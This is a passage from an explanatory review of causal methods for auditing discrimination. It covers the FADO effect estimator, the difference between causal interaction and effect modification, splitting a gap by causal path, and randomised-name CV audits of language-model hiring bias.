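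Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, present a method of that name that learns from simulated worlds instead. A neural network sees tables of data from many random causal models, and because the simulator knows each model's equations, it can calculate the true effect of every feature. The network learns to predict these effects from the table alone. For each feature, the target is

(E[Y | do(xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(xᵢ = −1)]) / standard deviation of Y

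where +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average.

The researchers tested FADO on 200 new worlds from each of 11 families, with five features and 512 records per world. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 in linear worlds and 0.74 in linear worlds with hidden confounders. For a baseline that used only each feature's correlation with the outcome, these correlations were 0.62 and 0.60. The new worlds came from the same families as the training worlds, so the results do not show how well FADO works when real data differ from those families.

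FADO depends on its training worlds even with unlimited data. If several causal models fit a table equally well, FADO should return the average of their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. For hours and caring, this average would again fall between 0 and 12 points. The shape of the noise can sometimes reveal the direction of a causal arrow, but not in linear systems with normally distributed noise. In a separate test on such systems, the correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.98 when the noise was not normal.

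FADO had mixed results in tests on real experiments. Across 124 randomised trials, its estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for this task. The researchers also added a noisy copy of the outcome to data from an e-mail marketing experiment. Changing this copy would not affect the outcome, but FADO gave it an effect of 1.03. It also underestimated the effect of the e-mail itself, at about zero. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and separating causes from other features, not for estimating the size of effects.

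FADO estimates the effects of single features, not their interactions. If repayment depends only on whether two evenly split features match, even a perfect version of FADO would estimate an effect of zero for each feature.

### What an explanation adds to a diagram

If causal conclusions require a diagram, the explanation may seem to add little, because an analyst with a diagram and suitable data can estimate effects without explaining a black-box model. Flaxman and colleagues cite a May 2026 theorem by Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim that no explanation method can satisfy all of a set of desirable properties without causal assumptions.

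Loftus and colleagues agree that causal explanations need causal assumptions, but reply that the causal diagram can be incomplete. To explain how a model's output depends on a feature, the analyst only needs to know which of the model's inputs that feature affects, so the diagram doesn't have to include the real outcome. A regulator can also supply a diagram for a model whose owner cares only about accuracy.

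Interactions allow another reply to the objection. Arrows from hours and contract type to repayment are compatible with any interaction between the two, because an arrow shows that one variable affects another but not how. The size and sign of the interaction have to come from a model fitted to data, though not necessarily the lender's model. For claims about the world, methods designed to estimate effects, like those Georgiades and Varnava used, are usually better, so the objection is largely right there. It is weaker if the question is how the lender's scores would change if applicants changed their working hours, because the analyst then needs both the lender's model, which determines the scores, and the diagram, which shows what else would change.

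When more than one diagram is plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest showing the range of results. Across the plausible diagrams for hours and caring, the effect of part-time work on predicted missed payments ranges from 0 to 12 points. The lender could narrow this range by asking applicants whether they started caring before or after they went part-time.

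## Testing discrimination as a causal claim

The statement "a lender refused her because she is a Black woman" makes a causal claim about two attributes. It implies that the lender would have decided differently if her race, her gender, or both had been different. To test the claim, an auditor has to decide which attributes to change, either in an experiment or hypothetically, and which to use only to group people.

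### Causal interaction and effect modification

The epidemiologist VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, separates two questions that researchers often treat as one. A causal interaction, as in the previous section, involves setting two variables from outside. If Y(a, b) is the outcome when someone sets A to a and B to b, there is a causal interaction when the interaction contrast is not zero on average:

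E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)] ≠ 0

Now let Y(a) be the outcome when someone sets only A. There is effect modification if the effect of A differs between people who already differ in B:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | B = 1] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | B = 0]

Effect modification and causal interaction can each occur without the other. In one of VanderWeele's examples, a randomised trial finds that a drug's effect on hypertension varies with hair colour, because hair colour is related to a gene that changes the response. Hair colour modifies the effect, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change it, so there is no causal interaction between hair colour and the drug.

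The opposite case is a trial of a weight-loss drug for children. If researchers set the amount of exercise, the drug lowers average weight by 12 units with a lot of exercise and by 7 with little. But children who choose to exercise also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug as much as exercise strengthens it. The drug therefore lowers average weight by 10 units in both exercisers and non-exercisers, which hides the interaction. VanderWeele considers exact cancellation unlikely, but partial cancellation could still make a large interaction look small.

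Suppose a bank sends payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers, and the reminders raise repayment by 10 percentage points among women and 2 among men. This is effect modification by sex, but it does not show that sex itself changes how people respond. Reminders may work better for people with irregular incomes, who may more often be women. The bank randomised only the reminders, not sex or the traits correlated with it. The same applies to subgroup results in any randomised trial.

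Studies of effect modification and causal interaction also need different adjustments. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review focusing on California, explains that someone studying effect modification should not adjust for common causes of the modifier and the outcome, because they are part of the reason the groups differ. Someone studying causal interaction must account for them. Of the 107 studies in the review that treated race or ethnicity as an effect modifier, 23 described their approach only with terms like "interaction" or "stratification", which leaves readers to guess which one the study examined.

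A bank deciding which customers to remind only needs to know whether the effect of a reminder differs between groups, which is called effect modification. A claim that a lender penalises the combination of race and sex requires evidence of a causal interaction between the two in the lender's decisions.

### Intersectionality as a causal claim

Some social scientists found it hard to derive testable predictions from intersectionality theory. In response, Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016) show in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory* that causal diagrams can express some of the theory's characteristic claims. One claim is that there is a causal interaction between categories, meaning that the effect of belonging to both is not the sum of the separate effects. Another is that some causal processes operate only for people in a particular combination of categories.

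Suppose an employer penalizes Black women, and nobody else, for wearing a certain hairstyle. In a causal diagram, the arrow from hairstyle to promotion would exist only for Black women. If few of them wear the hairstyle, the promotion rates of the four groups defined by race and sex might look almost additive. They could be exactly additive if some other process favoured Black women by the same amount. Changing the hairstyle in otherwise identical applications, separately for each group, would reveal the penalty in both cases.

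Since the combined effects that Crenshaw described can also be additive, finding no interaction would not show that an employer treated Black women fairly.

### Splitting a gap by causal path

Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, divides a gap between groups by causal path, whereas the methods in an earlier section divided it without identifying its cause. His diagram contains a protected attribute, the outcome, confounders of the two, and mediators, which the attribute affects and which in turn affect the outcome. The attribute can be related to the outcome directly, indirectly through the mediators, or through the confounders.

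Take an invented bank with majority and minority applicants. The direct path is the bank's response to an applicant's ethnicity. The indirect path runs through job histories, because employers discriminate too. Suppose a causal analysis gives these approval rates for majority applicants:

| | With their own job histories | With the job histories they would have as minority members |
|---|---|---|
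| Bank treats them as majority | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Bank treats them as minority | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Changing only the direct path costs 0.05, and changing only the indirect path costs 0.10. Changing both costs 0.35, so the interaction is

0.45 − 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.80 = −0.20

The three parts sum to the total effect, −0.05 − 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.35. (A formula in the introduction to Plečko's paper reverses the interaction's sign, which would give a total of +0.05, but his later definition uses the same sign as here.) More than half of the harm occurs only when both paths are active, because the bank penalizes a poor job history mainly when the applicant belongs to a minority.

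An analyst who doesn't report the interaction separately has to add its −0.20 to either the direct or the indirect effect. Judea Pearl's widely used formula changes the direct path first, which gives a direct effect of −0.05 and an indirect effect of −0.30. Changing the indirect path first gives a direct effect of −0.25 and an indirect effect of −0.10. The bank's lawyers would presumably prefer the first version because its direct effect is smaller, and the applicants' lawyers would prefer the second.

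The observed gap also includes confounding. Suppose minority applicants more often live in a region where the bank approves fewer people, for historical reasons that also explain where the minority lives. If neither path affected them, 0.76 of them would get loans, but the actual figure is 0.38. The full split is then:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.75 − 0.80 | −0.05 |
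| Indirect | 0.70 − 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Interaction of direct and indirect | 0.45 − 0.75 − 0.70 + 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Confounded | 0.76 − 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Interaction of causal and confounded | (0.38 − 0.76) − (0.45 − 0.80) | −0.03 |
| Observed gap | 0.38 − 0.80 | −0.42 |

The −0.03 appears because the two causal paths together lower the outcome by 0.38 for minority applicants but would lower it by only 0.35 for majority applicants. Plečko can divide this term further, according to whether the direct path, the indirect path or their interaction differs in strength between the groups.

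Only the rates 0.80 and 0.38 are observable. The analyst has to estimate the others using a model and a causal diagram with no hidden confounders. Plečko then estimates each interaction and tests whether it is zero. If an interaction does not differ significantly from zero, the analyst can drop the term and report a simpler split.

He proves that a nonzero interaction reflects a real one in the mechanism that produces the outcome, but a real interaction can average to zero. In one of his examples, the interaction is +1 for half of the population and −1 for the other half. In his simulations, the tests missed some real interactions even with 8,000 records. Dropping a term therefore makes the result easier to read but doesn't show that the paths act separately.

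An interaction between paths is also different from an interaction between features. For the lender in the first section, who marks down only part-time women, sex has no effect on hours, so there is no indirect path. The analysis therefore assigns the whole gap of −0.2 to the direct path and finds no interaction between paths, although the contrast between the four scores is −0.4. An analyst using Plečko's framework can still detect the combination by estimating the direct effect separately for part-time and full-time workers. Similarly, estimating the direct effect of race separately for women and men would test for effect modification by sex.

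### How often the paths interact in real data

Plečko applied five interaction tests to each of ten datasets. Of the 50 tests, ten were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce 2.5 on average. Three remained significant after he controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. He concludes that analysts may often be able to use the simpler split, but adds that more detailed tests could find more interactions.

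These figures say little about how often discrimination involves interactions. Only four of the datasets compared people by race or sex, while others looked at subjects such as alcohol content and the quality of wine. The results for the four were:

| Dataset | Comparison | Significant tests before correction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending, by race | 0 |
| US census, 2018 | Income, by sex | 2 |
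| Taiwanese credit cards | Default, by sex | 0 |
| Boston intensive care | Death, by race | 2 |

Plečko found no interactions between the causal paths from race to reoffending in the COMPAS data. This is compatible with Herbinger and colleagues' finding that all five features interacted in their model of COMPAS risk categories, because they modeled how the system rates defendants, not whether defendants reoffend.

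### Testing a targeting algorithm with a randomised trial

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. In *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023) combined interaction detection with data from two randomised trials. In one, a blood bank texted some of 60,000 potential donors to offer a small prize for donating. In the other, an online retailer e-mailed some of 100,000 customers to offer gifts for referring friends. Both organisations chose the recipients at random.

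The method has four steps:

1. Train one model on people who got the message and another on people who did not. The difference between their predictions estimates how much a message would change each person's behaviour, and an algorithm can use these estimates to choose whom to contact.
2. Evaluate the algorithm on people whose random assignment happened to match what it would have chosen. This estimates how it would perform without putting it into use.
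3. Imitate the models with one-feature curves and selected pair terms, using Archipelago to choose the pairs.
4. Remove terms that involve a sensitive feature, such as gender, and evaluate the algorithm again.

For the blood bank, curves for single features reproduced about 90% of the variation in a neural network's predictions, and adding pairs of features raised this to 98.5%. The network gave one pair, gender and weight, more influence than an additive model fitted directly to the donation records did, which suggests that the network exaggerated a pattern in the data.

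Enouen and colleagues measured fairness with two ratios between the sexes, where 100% means equality. One compares the shares of men and women whom the algorithm would contact, and the other compares donation rates among those contacted. Removing the gender and weight terms had these effects:

| | Contact ratio | Donation ratio | Economic benefit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.4% | 57.4% | 2.98 |
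| Terms removed | 98.6% | 59.7% | 2.98 |

Afterwards, the algorithm chose men and women at nearly equal rates, with no measurable downside. The donation ratio hardly moved, and since only about 1% of people donated, this small change may be due to chance. Even when the blood bank contacted people at random, the ratio was 62.8%, so most of the difference in donations did not come from the algorithm's choices.

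Removing 80% of the age terms raised the contact ratio for age from 85.0% to 98.4%, but removing all of them raised it only to 94.6%, probably because this overcorrected the original bias.

The trial randomised messages, but not gender, age or weight. It can therefore show that a message affects men and women differently (effect modification), but not that gender causes the difference. The interaction between gender and weight is a finding about the network. Removing it is an intervention on the algorithm, and the researchers could calculate the result for the people in the data.

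### CVs with randomised names

With language models, an auditor can vary both attributes. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, did this in a study that the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. Their own summary is VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned education, experience and skills, and added names that signalled race and gender. Five language models then scored the CVs from 0 to 100. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the differences from white men were:

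| | Score | Chance of scoring at least 80 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

A name associated with Black people lowered men's scores by 0.303 but raised women's by 0.156. The interaction contrast is 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = +0.459. The researchers set both signals, so this is a causal interaction in VanderWeele's sense. With equal numbers of men and women, the average racial gap is about −0.07, so an audit of race alone would have found less than a quarter of the penalty for Black men and missed the advantage for Black women.

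All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) also found that Black men fared especially badly. It simulated CV screening with a different kind of system, which uses language models to retrieve the CVs that best match a job.

Newer models behave differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models on race and 13 on gender, with over 24,000 paired postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white candidates in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024. By 2026 there was no significant gap.

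That is good news about race on average, but these gaps do not cover combinations of race and gender. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had given Black women an advantage over white women of 0.303 instead of 0.156, its average racial gap in An and colleagues' test would have been zero, even though Black men would have been at the same disadvantage as before. A new model therefore needs to pass a test that covers Black women, Black men, white women and white men separately.

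The two studies also found opposite gender effects. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women in An and colleagues' test but favoured men by 1.92 percentage points in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Differences in the tasks or model versions may explain this, but the conflict shows that calling a model biased in one direction on the basis of a single test is risky. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the test instrument can affect results about as much as demographic bias does.

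The wording of the job advertisement is one part of the task that matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied it in tests of six models. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates, and "communal" wording, which stresses qualities such as cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording with coded signs of exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76 out of a maximum of 1. A screening model could therefore pass an audit with one employer's advertisements and fail with another's. However, the effects came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Most CVs contain no such label, so the effects may be weaker in practice.

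### From the language model to the labour market

Because An and colleagues assigned names and qualifications at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gaps. The names caused the models to give different scores. But the names may also have suggested age or social class, as well as race and gender.

An and colleagues estimate that such biases could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 white women in the United States, even if employers used the models only for entry-level jobs. The estimate assumes that employers use scores like GPT-3.5 Turbo's with a cut-off of 80, and it does not establish whether recruiters would follow them. The experiment cannot show how human employers behave. An and colleagues note that the models' pattern of bias differs markedly from the human biases found in earlier labour-market studies. They suggest that training data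 and overcorrection by developers contributed to this pattern, but did not test either explanation.

Randomising qualifications also removes the indirect path. In the labour market, discrimination by schools and previous employers affects what people can put on their CVs, but in the experiment every group has equally good CVs on average. The test therefore measures only the direct path, and the result can depend on which CVs the researchers write. For the invented bank, the direct effect would be −0.05 with the majority's job histories and −0.25 with the minority's. Realistic CVs would help with this. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of matched CVs, cites PopResume, a project that evaluates screening models causally with a dataset representative of the population.

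### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Changing a name on a CV does not change anyone's race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that discrimination should not be defined as the effect of race, as if race were a treatment in a medical trial. On her view, race is a social category made up of relations and meanings, so we cannot remove it from a person and leave everything else the same. She argued that whether an act is discriminatory depends on what the category means in a society and why treating people that way is wrong.

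Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied a similar argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A diagram of university admissions might have an arrow from sex to choice of department. If expectations about what women study are part of what makes sex a social category, that arrow is misleading, because it represents part of the category as one of its effects. It would then make no sense to intervene on sex while holding such features fixed, or to split the effect of sex into direct and indirect parts.

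One reply is to intervene on what the decision-maker perceives. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011, and CV experiments already work this way. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements such as names, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change separately. Bright and colleagues also argue that belonging to a demographic category can have causal effects.

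Another reply is to intervene on something other than the sensitive attribute. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of asking whether attending weekly religious services has different effects on people born in Australia and in Egypt, which doesn't require imagining a change to anyone's birthplace. Enouen and colleagues likewise treat the algorithm's decision as the intervention, partly because of doubts about intervening on sensitive attributes.

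An auditor who replaces a signal of race must still judge what else to change. Suppose a CV lists membership of a Black students' association. If the auditor changes only the name, the new CV may look odd, but if the auditor also replaces the association, the two CVs differ in more than the name. The experiment cannot determine which comparison is fair. That depends on what counts as a signal of race and what counts as a qualification. Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point.

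The objection barely weakens the narrow finding that a model gives the same CV a lower score under a different name, but it is more serious for variation analysis. The figure of 0.70 for the invented bank depends on there being a definite answer to what job histories majority applicants would have had as members of the minority. That answer could depend on whether we imagine them changing groups at birth or on their first day of work.

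An analyst can avoid that question by asking what would happen to the gap if someone changed the job histories instead. VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed this approach to racial disparities in 2014. Setting regional differences aside, the approval rate for the bank's minority applicants is 0.45. Giving them the majority's job histories would raise it to 0.75, and stopping the bank from responding to ethnicity would raise it to 0.70. Either change would remove most of the 0.35 gap, because each also removes the interaction.
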